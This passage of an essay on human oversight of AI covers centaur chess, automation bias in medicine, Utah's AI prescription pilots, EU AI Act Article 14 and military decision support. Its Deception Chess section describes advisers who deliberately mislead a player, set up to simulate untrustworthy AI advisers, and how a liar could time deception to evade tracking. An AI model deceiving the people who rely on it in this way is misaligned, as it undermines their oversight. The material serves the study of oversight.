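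The students with the button had more say over their help but ended up less able to play without it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that control requires ability to match authority, and the button gave the students more authority while slowing the growth of the ability they would need to judge the help. The result also counts somewhat against Lange's hope that people who stay alert to a machine's limits will keep their skills, because these students knew the danger and pressed the button anyway. But they were still learning, and the experiment doesn't show how fast a master would lose existing skill.

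An extreme case comes from Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a participant whose first message to an AI assistant was "[W]here?!" and whose next four were all "now?". The assistant named a square and the participant played there. The participant had full authority over every move but chose to act as a relay, the role Huang was given in Seoul. The paper presents the exchange as an example of how pure delegation can score well while play without the assistant suffers.

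### Choosing between two proposals

The engine would clearly have done better alone in all of these experiments, so none of them tests for synergy. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, built teams in which the engine might not have done better alone, and used programs for every role. They replaced the human with a 1900-rated version of Maia, a program trained on human games to predict what a person would play. Its partner was a version of Leela that played without searching ahead, which made it much weaker than usual and slightly weaker than Maia.

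On each turn both partners propose a move. If the moves differ, a third program, the manager, chooses which one the team plays. The team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, from 500 opening positions with each colour.

| Who chooses the moves | Average score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Expert manager, shallowest search | 0.48 |
| Expert manager, best result | 0.50 |
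| Trained manager | 0.54 |
| Oracle | 0.80 |
| The expert, free to play any move | 0.94 |

The expert manager was a much stronger version of Stockfish, which evaluated the two partners' proposals and picked the better one. Picking at random gave a score between the partners' individual scores, so the gain came from choosing well and not just from variety.

The trained manager was a neural network that received the position as input, but not the proposed moves, so it had to learn which partner to choose in each kind of position. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein took positions where the partners disagreed and played out the game from each of the two moves, with the current manager making the remaining choices. They used the results to train the next version of the manager, then repeated the process.

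The oracle had the unfair advantage of an exact copy of the opponent, which it used to play out both proposals to the end of the game and pick whichever led to the better result. Nobody could use it in a real match without having the opponent's program. Its results show roughly how well a very good chooser could do with these two partners. The true maximum may be higher, because the oracle simplified each simulated game by letting the better partner make all the remaining moves.

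The last row of the table matters most for human approvers. With the deepest search that Shoresh and Loewenstein gave it, the expert would have scored 0.94 against this opponent if it could have chosen its moves freely. As a manager, it never scored above 0.50. It was by far the strongest player on its team and chose the move whenever its partners disagreed, but it could not play a good move that neither had proposed or reject a bad one that both had proposed.

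Suppose that a game has ten positions in which only one move is good enough, and that each partner independently misses that move 30 percent of the time. Both partners then miss it 9 percent of the time. The chance that this happens at least once in the game is 1 − 0.91^10, or about 61 percent, and no manager can prevent it. The chance is higher if the partners tend to overlook the same moves.

The restricted choice explains only part of the loss. The oracle picked from proposals by the same partners and scored 0.80, so the expert must also have chosen badly. Like Stockfish advising a club player, it rated each proposal as if a strong engine would play the rest of the game, when Maia and Leela would be proposing the next moves too. This is probably why searching deeper hardly helped. The trained manager had less chess knowledge but more information about its partners, and it did better. The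 comparison with the oracle can't show exactly how much of the loss came from each cause, because the oracle also had advance information about the opponent's replies.

People who approve an engine's moves are in the expert's position but lack its strength. If they can only choose from a list, whoever makes the list largely determines what can happen, however carefully they choose. A client who can play a move that isn't on the list escapes this limit, as Cramton and Stephen did with their queen move against Dobrov. A weaker player who only wants to win gains little from that freedom on most turns. It matters more to a player with a goal the engine doesn't optimize for, since the engine doesn't select moves to serve that goal.

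Shoresh and Loewenstein then made the partners unequal. They kept Maia the same and paired it with increasingly strong versions of Leela, against opponents of matching strength. When Leela was only somewhat stronger than Maia, the expert manager and the trained manager both still beat Leela alone, and the expert did better than the trained manager. When the gap was wider, neither manager beat Leela alone. Only the oracle, which could not take part in a real game, still did, and it rarely chose Maia's move. The weaker partner could therefore help even a far stronger one, but only in a few important positions that the other managers did not find.

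This result is discouraging for human overrides. A person working with a much stronger engine may well be right occasionally when the engine is wrong, and those few occasions may be valuable. But the team benefits only if someone can recognise them without also overriding the engine on the many occasions when the person is wrong.

The experiment also did not produce a rule of thumb for when to trust which partner. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared the positions where the trained manager preferred Maia with those where it preferred Leela, using features such as the number of pieces left, the pawn structure and the freedom of the king. No feature scored above 0.61 on a measure where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means the largest possible difference. A simple manager that added up weighted features always chose the same partner. A deep network using the same features did better than Maia alone,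 with 0.47, so the features contain some useful information, but not in a form that a player could learn. Someone who relied on the trained manager would again face Yudkowsky's problem of trusting a choice without understanding the reason for it.

No people took part, which is a serious limitation. Maia predicts just over half of the moves that humans play, and it can't ask its partner a question, try out a line or remember that the engine went wrong in a similar position last week. Centaur players could do all of these, and may have found more of the important moments than the managers. The trained manager was also trained with only one pair of partners against one opponent, so it might be of little use to any other team.

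### Picking the piece or picking the move

A person and an engine can also choose a move together. In the chess variant hand-and-brain, the "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" chooses a legal move with a piece of that type. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) used this format with teams made up only of programs, with a version of Maia trained on the games of players rated 1100 as the weaker partner. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) used it with people and let them choose their role on every turn.

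The researchers recruited 21 players from a local chess club, with ratings from 400 to 2200. The partner was Maia again, set to play like someone rated 1500, but the players knew only that it was an AI. Over 1,167 moves, the players chose to be the hand 609 times and the brain 558 times. They switched roles on 405 moves, a little over a third. They won 13 games, drew four and lost four against programs of about their own strength. These results don't show that the team was better than the person, because nobody measured how the same players would have done alone.

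Moves were worse after a switch. By Stockfish's evaluation, they worsened the position by about 0.79 pawns on average, compared with 0.60 when the player stayed in the same role. Switching may not have caused this. Webcam recordings showed that players' eyes wandered more over the board before they switched, so they may have switched because they were already having trouble.

In interviews, many participants felt that being the brain gave them more control. One wanted to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in", after an early move by the AI had cost a knight. Another tried to force the AI to do what they wanted. Players often preferred to be the hand when there were too many possibilities and they were glad to have someone narrow them down. But one player found that role stressful, because a surprising choice of piece by the brain made them second-guess themselves. Being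 the brain was also demanding, which one player called "double thinking", because the brain has to pick a piece and guess what the partner will do with it.

In a small test, one player took the role of the hand on a turn with an obvious move, to see whether the AI would pick a piece that was under attack and needed to get away. This reverses the planted mistake, since here the person checks the machine. An easy turn is a sensible time to do this because the player can recognise a wrong answer.

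It is tempting to measure how the two partners divide control by how much each one narrows down the choice. Information theory has a unit for this. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, and a choice among n equally likely options carries log₂ n bits. Suppose a player has ten pieces that can move, with three moves each. This makes 30 options, or 4.9 bits. If one partner picks the exact piece and the other picks its move, the choice divides like this:

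log₂ 30 = log₂ 10 + log₂ 3, or 4.9 = 3.3 + 1.6

A partner who picks the exact piece supplies about two thirds of the information, but the brain in this experiment named only the type of piece. If the ten pieces are four pawns, two knights, two bishops, a rook and a queen, a brain who says "pawn" leaves the hand with 12 moves to choose from. When all 30 moves are equally likely, the type carries about 2.1 bits on average and the hand's choice about 2.8. By this measure the hand does more than half of the deciding, yet many players felt more in control as the brain.

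Their feeling may be mistaken, but the bits don't show that, because they measure the number of alternatives and not how much depends on the choice. If the queen is under attack and only one of her three moves is safe, the brain's choice of "queen" is obvious, and the hand's choice among those moves, worth 1.6 bits, decides the game. If the king is in check and has one legal move, a brain who says "king" determines the move. A brain who wants to keep the AI from moving a valuable piece can say "pawn" instead, and any of the 12 pawn moves the AI might then play serves that aim equally well.

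Measuring control in bits also ignores the chooser's reasons. A brain who picks at random among the ten pieces supplies the full 3.3 bits without understanding the position. An approver who carefully reads every proposal and blocks one in a hundred supplies only about 0.08 bits per move, even if the blocked moves are the ones that would have done real harm. Under the tracking condition, the approver has the better claim to control.

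### Advisers who may be wrong or lying

People can take too little advice as well as too much. For *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) asked players at chess tournaments to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their answers after advice from a stronger or weaker player. The later version of the paper, *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, specifies that the players saw the adviser's answers. The participants ignored too much of the advice. It could have brought weak players closer to strong ones, but it didn't, partly because weak players lost more by sticking to their first idea.

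This is the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The advisers here were people, which may explain some of the difference, since a chess player may find it easier to doubt a stronger club member than an engine. With either kind of adviser, someone who stubbornly keeps their own answer is no more in control than someone who copies the adviser's, because neither would respond differently to better or worse advice.

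Members of the online forum LessWrong organised *Deception Chess*, a series of games meant to simulate the situation of a person who relies on AI advisers without knowing which ones to trust. In the first game, Alex A played against the engine Komodo 12 with advice from three people, one honest and two trying to mislead him. Someone else had assigned these roles at random and told the advisers privately.

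This is a hard position for the client. Voting doesn't work, because the liars are in the majority and can agree on a bad move. Tracking how each adviser's moves turn out helps only slowly. A few positions decide most games, so a clever liar gives sound advice until one of them comes up. An adviser who lies on three moves out of forty is honest 92.5 percent of the time, and the game may be lost before the client notices the first lie. The client could ask the advisers to explain their advice and criticise one another's lines, which may well be the best approach, but a strong player can make a bad move sound convincing to a weak one.

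A single game can't show how well people cope with lying advisers. The player might have lost to Komodo even with three honest advisers, or won because the liars were unconvincing. Suppose a player would win half of such games with honest advice and a third with two liars, ignoring draws. The organisers would need nearly 70 games with liars to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, even if they already knew the result with honest advisers. A quicker test would be to give many players single positions in which strong players agree on the best move, and count how often the liars talk them out of it.

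## Studies of decision-support tools in medicine and administration

A researcher can use a stronger engine to check whether a chess player was right to reject an engine's move. There is no comparable check for decisions in hospitals and courts. A radiologist may learn only weeks later whether a shadow on an X-ray was pneumonia, or may never learn because the patient recovered anyway. A judge who detains a defendant with a high risk score can't find out whether that person would have come back for trial.

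The person may also have information that the software lacks. A doctor may have noticed that a patient is confused about which pills he takes, whereas a club player can add almost nothing to an engine's evaluation of a position. An override that looks wrong in the records may therefore have been right for a reason nobody wrote down.

These problems affect all research on decision-support tools, software that recommends or ranks options for a person who formally decides. Experimenters mostly use cases with settled answers, but even those answers can be doubtful. For *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) took statements labeled true or false from a large public database. When they checked 50, they disagreed with the official answer on three and couldn't settle another three.

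The usual baseline for this research is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The gap between the teams and the better partner was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (effect size −0.23). The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions and where the AI was the stronger partner.

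*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect some of this. It considers fixed rules for combining two forecasters' probabilities into one yes-or-no answer. Unless such a rule practically always follows the same forecaster, it does worse than the less accurate of the two in some situations. The safe exception is a partner who corrects only obvious errors. The theorem is about guarantees, so a team can still do well if someone knows enough about how its members' mistakes are related.

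### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each. Participants saw each statement alongside GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. GPT-4o, made by OpenAI, was among the best models when the experiment took place in 2024. The researchers had calibrated the estimates, so about 70 percent of the statements marked "70 percent" were true. Participants could search the web, and they learned the right answer after each judgment.

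The participants judged 73.5 percent of the statements correctly, and would have got 73.3 percent right by copying the AI. The totals were close because the participants did much better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI's estimate was 50 percent, and it could only guess, they were right 62 percent of the time. When its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better to copy it.

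Participants also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was completely uncertain. This would have been sensible if they had then accepted the estimate, but they still overruled it too often. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the excessive overruling almost entirely to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI's estimate but too much to their own impressions, so the estimate had too little influence on their final judgment. Working less only slightly affected the quality of their own information.

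The researchers then recruited new participants to compare different ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| A person, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| A person who sees the estimate | 72.3% |
| A person who sees only one of three broad levels | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise a person without the estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise a person who sees the estimate | 74.9% |

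The best arrangement gave the AI the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest. With the work divided this way, showing people the AI's estimate made no detectable difference. People improved the result almost entirely by taking over the cases the AI was unsure about.

When a person decided every case, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower than under the best arrangement, or 26 more mistakes in every thousand statements. Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may still prefer people to make the final decisions. That preference is about control, so accuracy figures can't refute it. But people in this experiment often used their authority to overrule good estimates out of overconfidence, which weakens the case for letting them keep it.

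The researchers also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. The best arrangement would send a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. In centaur chess, the advantage of human-engine teams over engines alone similarly shrank as engines improved.

### Radiologists who counted the evidence twice

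*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists, rather than paid volunteers, assessed cases with and without AI predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI didn't have. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. Moehring says in an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that over 225 radiologists took part and that the AI alone was better than about three quarters of them.

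The radiologists moved towards the AI's assessment when they saw it, but not far enough. Seeing the assessment made them more accurate when the AI was confident, particularly that a patient didn't have the condition, but less accurate when it was uncertain.

The researchers' explanation is that the radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. Suppose 10 percent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30 percent, and the AI, from the same shadow, also reports 30 percent. If the shadow is all that either of them has to go on, the right answer is still 30 percent. But a radiologist who takes the two readings as separate evidence will calculate:

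odds = (3/7) × (3/7) ÷ (1/9) ≈ 1.65, or a probability of about 62 percent

She now thinks the patient probably has the condition, although she has learned nothing new. The same mistake matters less when the AI is confidently right, because it only makes her more certain of the right answer.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. This would improve the average result, but for some patients no doctor would look at the image.

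Physicians have also made too little use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave a randomly chosen group of physicians access to such a model. The trial had 50 participants, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Physicians with the model scored 76 percent and those with only conventional resources scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

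### When the advice is wrong

People who pay too little attention to good advice are often also prone to automation bias, in which they accept a machine's bad advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains that the cleanest way to measure this bias is to count the cases in which someone abandons a correct judgment for the machine's wrong one. This requires recording the person's judgment before they see the advice. Otherwise an experimenter can't tell whether the machine misled them or they would have made the same mistake anyway.

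*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

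An error rate of 12 in 40 is much higher than anyone should accept from a real product, and radiologists who had used it for months might have noticed how often it was wrong. But rare errors are easier to miss, so the real catch rate could be even lower. The study shows that experience only partly protects against such errors, even when the expert could have made the right call alone.

Training in AI doesn't seem to fully protect physicians from its errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 percent did. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some in which the researchers had inserted serious errors. The second group's diagnostic reasoning was significantly worse.

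These results are compatible with the evidence that people underuse AI. Someone who moves halfway towards every suggestion, good or bad, ignores too much of the good advice and accepts too much of the bad. Telling them to trust the machine more or less would only replace one kind of mistake with the other, because they still wouldn't be distinguishing good advice from bad.

The way a tool presents its advice also seems to matter. In the fact-checking experiment, people saw a probability and had time to search for evidence, while the mammogram readers saw a specific category from a system that had just been right ten times in a row. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In an experiment it describes, 2,784 participants checked AI labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction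 took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

### Remedies

Effort is perhaps the easiest of these causes to change. If an official can approve a recommendation with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the form will discourage some justified rejections. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on people who check AI suggestions, recommends requiring the same amount of work whatever the AI suggests. It also considers excluding people who accept or reject everything, but warns that this may not change the underlying pattern. Such a rule would miss less extreme cases, such as a reviewer who rejects one recommendation in fifty at random.

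Explanations are a more popular remedy, with mixed results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group had no AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Neither of the other formats clearly improved accuracy.

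Part of that advantage may have come from more accurate advice rather than from users' better judgment. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues analyzed only cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, though this also excluded the cases where AI support made the most difference.

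The ranked list was the most worrying format because radiologists adopted its first diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of cases where that diagnosis was wrong, compared with about 30 percent for step-by-step reasoning. The list may have made its first item look as though it had already been checked against the alternatives, even though doctors make such lists themselves to avoid settling on one idea too early. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise finds that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

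A more promising trial gave physicians cues about when to be suspicious of AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes how 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be quite small.

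Three other language models produced the ratings behind the traffic light. Physicians therefore did better at checking one model because they could use other models' ratings to decide where to look, which is useful but not quite independent human scrutiny. A physician who learns to rely on the light may stop reading recommendations marked green, and will then miss an error that all the models share. The average score doesn't show how physicians did when the light was misleading.

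### The arithmetic of review

Both failings affect whether human review is worthwhile. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are bad. If a reviewer catches half of the bad ones but wrongly overrides 5 percent of the 980 good ones, she prevents 10 errors and introduces 49.

This doesn't necessarily make her review a failure, because the two kinds of error may differ greatly in cost. If a bad recommendation would do B units of harm and a wrong override does W, her review pays when

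10 × B > 49 × W, or B/W > 4.9

So a bad recommendation must do more than 4.9 times as much harm as a wrong override, before counting the reviewer's time. A missed cancer easily meets this condition if a wrong override only leads to a second scan, but the condition is much harder to meet if the override sends a healthy patient to surgery.

More generally, let b be the share of recommendations that are bad, c the share of those that the reviewer catches, and f the share of good recommendations that she wrongly overrides. The threshold is

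B/W > (1 − b) × f / (b × c)

Automation bias lowers c, and if the reviewer catches only a fifth of the bad recommendations, she avoids four errors and the threshold rises to about 12. A fifth is roughly the rate at which the inexperienced mammogram readers got the answer right despite a wrong suggestion. Overconfidence raises f. If she still catches half of the bad recommendations but wrongly overrides 10 percent of the good ones, she makes 98 errors and the threshold is 9.8.

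The threshold also rises as the tool improves. If the tool makes two bad recommendations in 1,000 instead of 20, the same reviewer prevents one error and introduces about 50. She would have to override more selectively, which is hard to learn when only one override in 51 is right and she may not find out which one.

Reducing wrong overrides can help more than catching more errors. A reviewer who overrides only when she is very sure might catch just a quarter of the 20 bad recommendations but wrongly reject only one good one in 500. She prevents five errors and introduces about two, so her review does more good than harm even if a bad recommendation is only half as harmful as a wrong override. *A No Free Lunch Theorem* singles out this role, a partner who corrects only what is obviously wrong, as safe. However, 15 of the bad recommendations remain in place, so the protection is limited.

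### Tools in actual use

Experiments last an hour or two, while a judge or doctor may use the same tool for years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes research by Stevenson (2018) on judges in Kentucky who received recommendations from a tool that scored defendants' risk. The judges adjusted their decisions to the recommendations at first, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. An experiment during the first months would have found a strong influence that might have mostly disappeared a few years later.

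A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested whether physicians copied an AI's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the AI's help from those of physicians who did not, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the groups. This is evidence against wholesale copying in that setting, but it doesn't show that physicians weighed the AI's assessments carefully, because ignoring them would also have left the notes unchanged.

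Companies often publish agreement rates, which are the reverse of override rates. Doctronic, whose AI handles prescription renewals in Utah, says it matches physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments there, reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). If every disagreement led to an override, the override rates would be about 1 percent and less than 4 percent. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures how long clinicians spent reviewing the recommendations or how many of those they accepted were wrong.

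### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets companies apply for temporary relief from state rules so that the state can study new uses of AI. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that in October 2026 the state allowed Nolla's system to issue initial prescriptions for acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system can choose only from approved creams and gels. It must refuse or refer certain patients, including those who are pregnant or have severe acne.

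Physicians check less as the one-year pilot goes on. For the first 100 patients, they must approve every prescription before it goes out. For up to 500 patients after that, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. In the third stage, a physician reviews only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the company's own account in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) both specify a monthly sample of at least 10 percent. Both also say that two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage.

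In the first stage, the physicians are in the loop as approvers. By the third, they are closer to what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls "over the loop", where people set objectives and review overall performance. At that stage, they cannot notice a mistake in nine out of ten prescriptions unless the patient complains, has a side effect or triggers one of the system's rules for calling in a human.

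The second physician in the first stage should help, but perhaps less than hoped. Suppose each physician catches half of the bad prescriptions and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the good ones, and either can stop a prescription. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 15 of the 20 bad prescriptions in every 1,000 and wrongly block about 96 good ones. If both have seen the same AI recommendation and it misleads them in the same way, they may catch only 10. Cautious reviewers suit this setting because wrongly blocking an acne cream usually causes little more than a delay.

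To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The reviewer in the earlier example overrode 59 of 1,000 recommendations, 10 of them correctly. She agreed with the tool 94.1 percent of the time, so it would fail the agreement requirement. If she had approved everything without reading it, agreement would have been 100 percent and the tool would have passed. Automation bias among reviewers therefore makes the system look safer, which leads to less review of its work.

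The absence of serious events in a small group is also weak evidence about rare harms. If the true rate were 3 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none among 100 patients. With 500 patients, the chance would be about the same at a rate of 0.6 percent. Sampling is also slow to detect deterioration. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 20 are bad, a 10 percent sample contains about two of them, and a reviewer who catches half finds about one. If the number of bad prescriptions doubled to 40, the reviewer would still find one or none in about two months out of five.

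Utah has other safeguards, though the low risk of the treatments may matter more than any of the reviews. Full human review must resume after a serious adverse event, and the state can end the agreement at any time. Independent auditors examine records and try to break the system's guardrails. These tests would be more informative if auditors also slipped known bad prescriptions into the physicians' queue, because the reviewers may be the weak point rather than the software.

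The earlier Doctronic pilot shows how much weight officials put on a physician's approval. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state declined, and officials argued in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that disagreements between the system and clinicians had posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring for the cases clinicians noticed, but an error the clinician missed would not have appeared as a disagreement.

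The state has since tightened one condition for Doctronic, whose system could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Each group of medications must now reach 250 separately, which makes it harder for a good record on common drugs to hide a poor one on others. Critics object to the whole staged design. The consumer group Public Citizen warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

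Every prescription in these pilots still goes out under a named physician's licence, even if that physician never saw it. A physician answerable for hundreds of unseen prescriptions may fall short of the standard that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues set for responsibility. The best defence is that physicians set the protocol in advance, much as Devitt proposes for systems that nobody can usefully supervise as they run. That defence works if the named physician had a real say in the protocol and can stop the system when it goes wrong.

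### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many tools used in medicine, hiring, public benefits, policing and courts. Companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely.

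The article names automation bias and requires companies to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, especially when it gives information or recommendations for human decisions. For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

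Some of the requirements are easy to meet. A company can build a stop button and a way to reject recommendations, tell people about a system's limits, and warn them about automation bias. Nearly all the participants in these experiments could reject the AI's advice. The evidence is much less encouraging about whether people will then oversee the system well. The fact-checkers had to answer questions showing they understood that the AI's estimates were calibrated, but they still misused the estimates. The physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice contained errors, and the chess students who kept pressing a button for the best move knew they relied on it too much.

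Whether a company complies therefore depends largely on how regulators interpret "effectively". They could require only that a trained person has the information and the power to intervene, a standard most companies can meet, including some whose overseers approve everything. If they also require overseers to catch a good share of the errors without rejecting too many sound recommendations, no study here shows that a company can reliably comply. The traffic-light trial comes closest, but the improvement was modest and was measured over only an afternoon's worth of cases.

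Long use may make the stricter standard harder to meet. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "Oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly watch a system lose the practice they need when something unusual happens. It recommends that designers treat the quality of oversight as measurable from how people behave. For Article 14, this could mean testing reviewers in the same way as an approver in chess, by planting errors and having them record a judgment before they see the recommendation. A hospital would have to remove the planted errors before they reached a patient, and plant enough to estimate a catch rate. If a reviewer caught 10 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent.

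## Military decision support and the analogy with chess

An army can plant false targets in an exercise to test how carefully soldiers check a machine's recommendations. It can hardly do so in combat, where it most needs to know. By contrast, a hospital that plants errors to test its reviewers can remove the errors before they reach a patient. American defence thinkers have often argued about the soldier's role by analogy with centaur chess. They took up the analogy in 2015, ten years after two amateurs with three computers won the first large freestyle tournament.

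### How centaur chess reached the Pentagon

In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (March 2015), Paul Scharre, a former infantryman who had led the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons policy, advised militaries to "take a cue" from advanced chess. He thought people and programs played better chess together than either could alone. Machines were fast and precise, he wrote, but brittle, often failing badly in conditions their programmers had not foreseen, while people cope better with surprises.

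Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, presented the idea to a larger audience that November. Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army* reports that he called the amateurs' victory "a bigger deal" than Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov. Work wanted machines that help people make better decisions faster. His best existing example was the F-35, a fighter whose computers combine data from many sensors and display the result on the pilot's helmet. He thought fully automated systems would struggle against an enemy who keeps changing strategy, because their algorithms rely on old data. But he made exceptions for missile defence and for cyber and electronic attacks, which leave no time for a person to decide.

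Scharre called the idea "centaur warfighting" in a 2016 law journal article. He also described it in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that Work had once run. The report distinguishes three roles a person may have in the use of a weapon. The essential operator makes the weapon work, the moral agent judges whether force is justified, and the fail-safe stops the weapon if it malfunctions or the situation changes.

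The crew of an American F-15E acted as essential operator, moral agent and fail-safe over Serbia in April 1999. They were steering a missile towards a suspected radar, using the picture from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. A GPS-guided bomb needs no steering, but a crew that can watch the target and call off the bomb can still act as moral agent and fail-safe. Scharre proposes automating the essential operator's work and keeping people in the other two roles.

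*Conscientious Centaurs*, published by Marine Corps University, finds that most of the literature and most future operational concepts embrace human-machine teams. In *Weak Human, Strong Force*, Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022) apply the chess results to training. They start from Kasparov's conclusion that weak players with a better process had beaten strong players with a worse one. They use "weak" to describe someone who understands how the machine works but isn't an expert in the subject, and they want military entrance exams to test for that understanding.

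Phillips-Levine and colleagues describe an AI system that detects a hostile country's oil companies closing refineries for maintenance while its outbound tankers load late. The system reports that the country is preparing economic blackmail. An analyst can best judge this report if she knows which delays the system counted and how unusual they are. But they think a pilot with seconds to dodge a missile needs only to know that the system works and to trust it.

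### The argument from chess

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the case that Work and Scharre made runs roughly like this:

1. In chess, a person and an engine together play better than either does alone.
2. They do so because the engine supplies speed and precision, while the person supplies strategy and flexibility.
3. War rewards the same combination.
4. Armed forces will therefore fight better with teams in which machines advise and people decide than with people or machines alone.

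The claim about chess is out of date, since engines playing alone had caught up with centaurs by about 2007. The CNAS report conceded in a footnote that people add nothing when they have only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, and predicted that this limit would lengthen until people added nothing no matter how much time they had.

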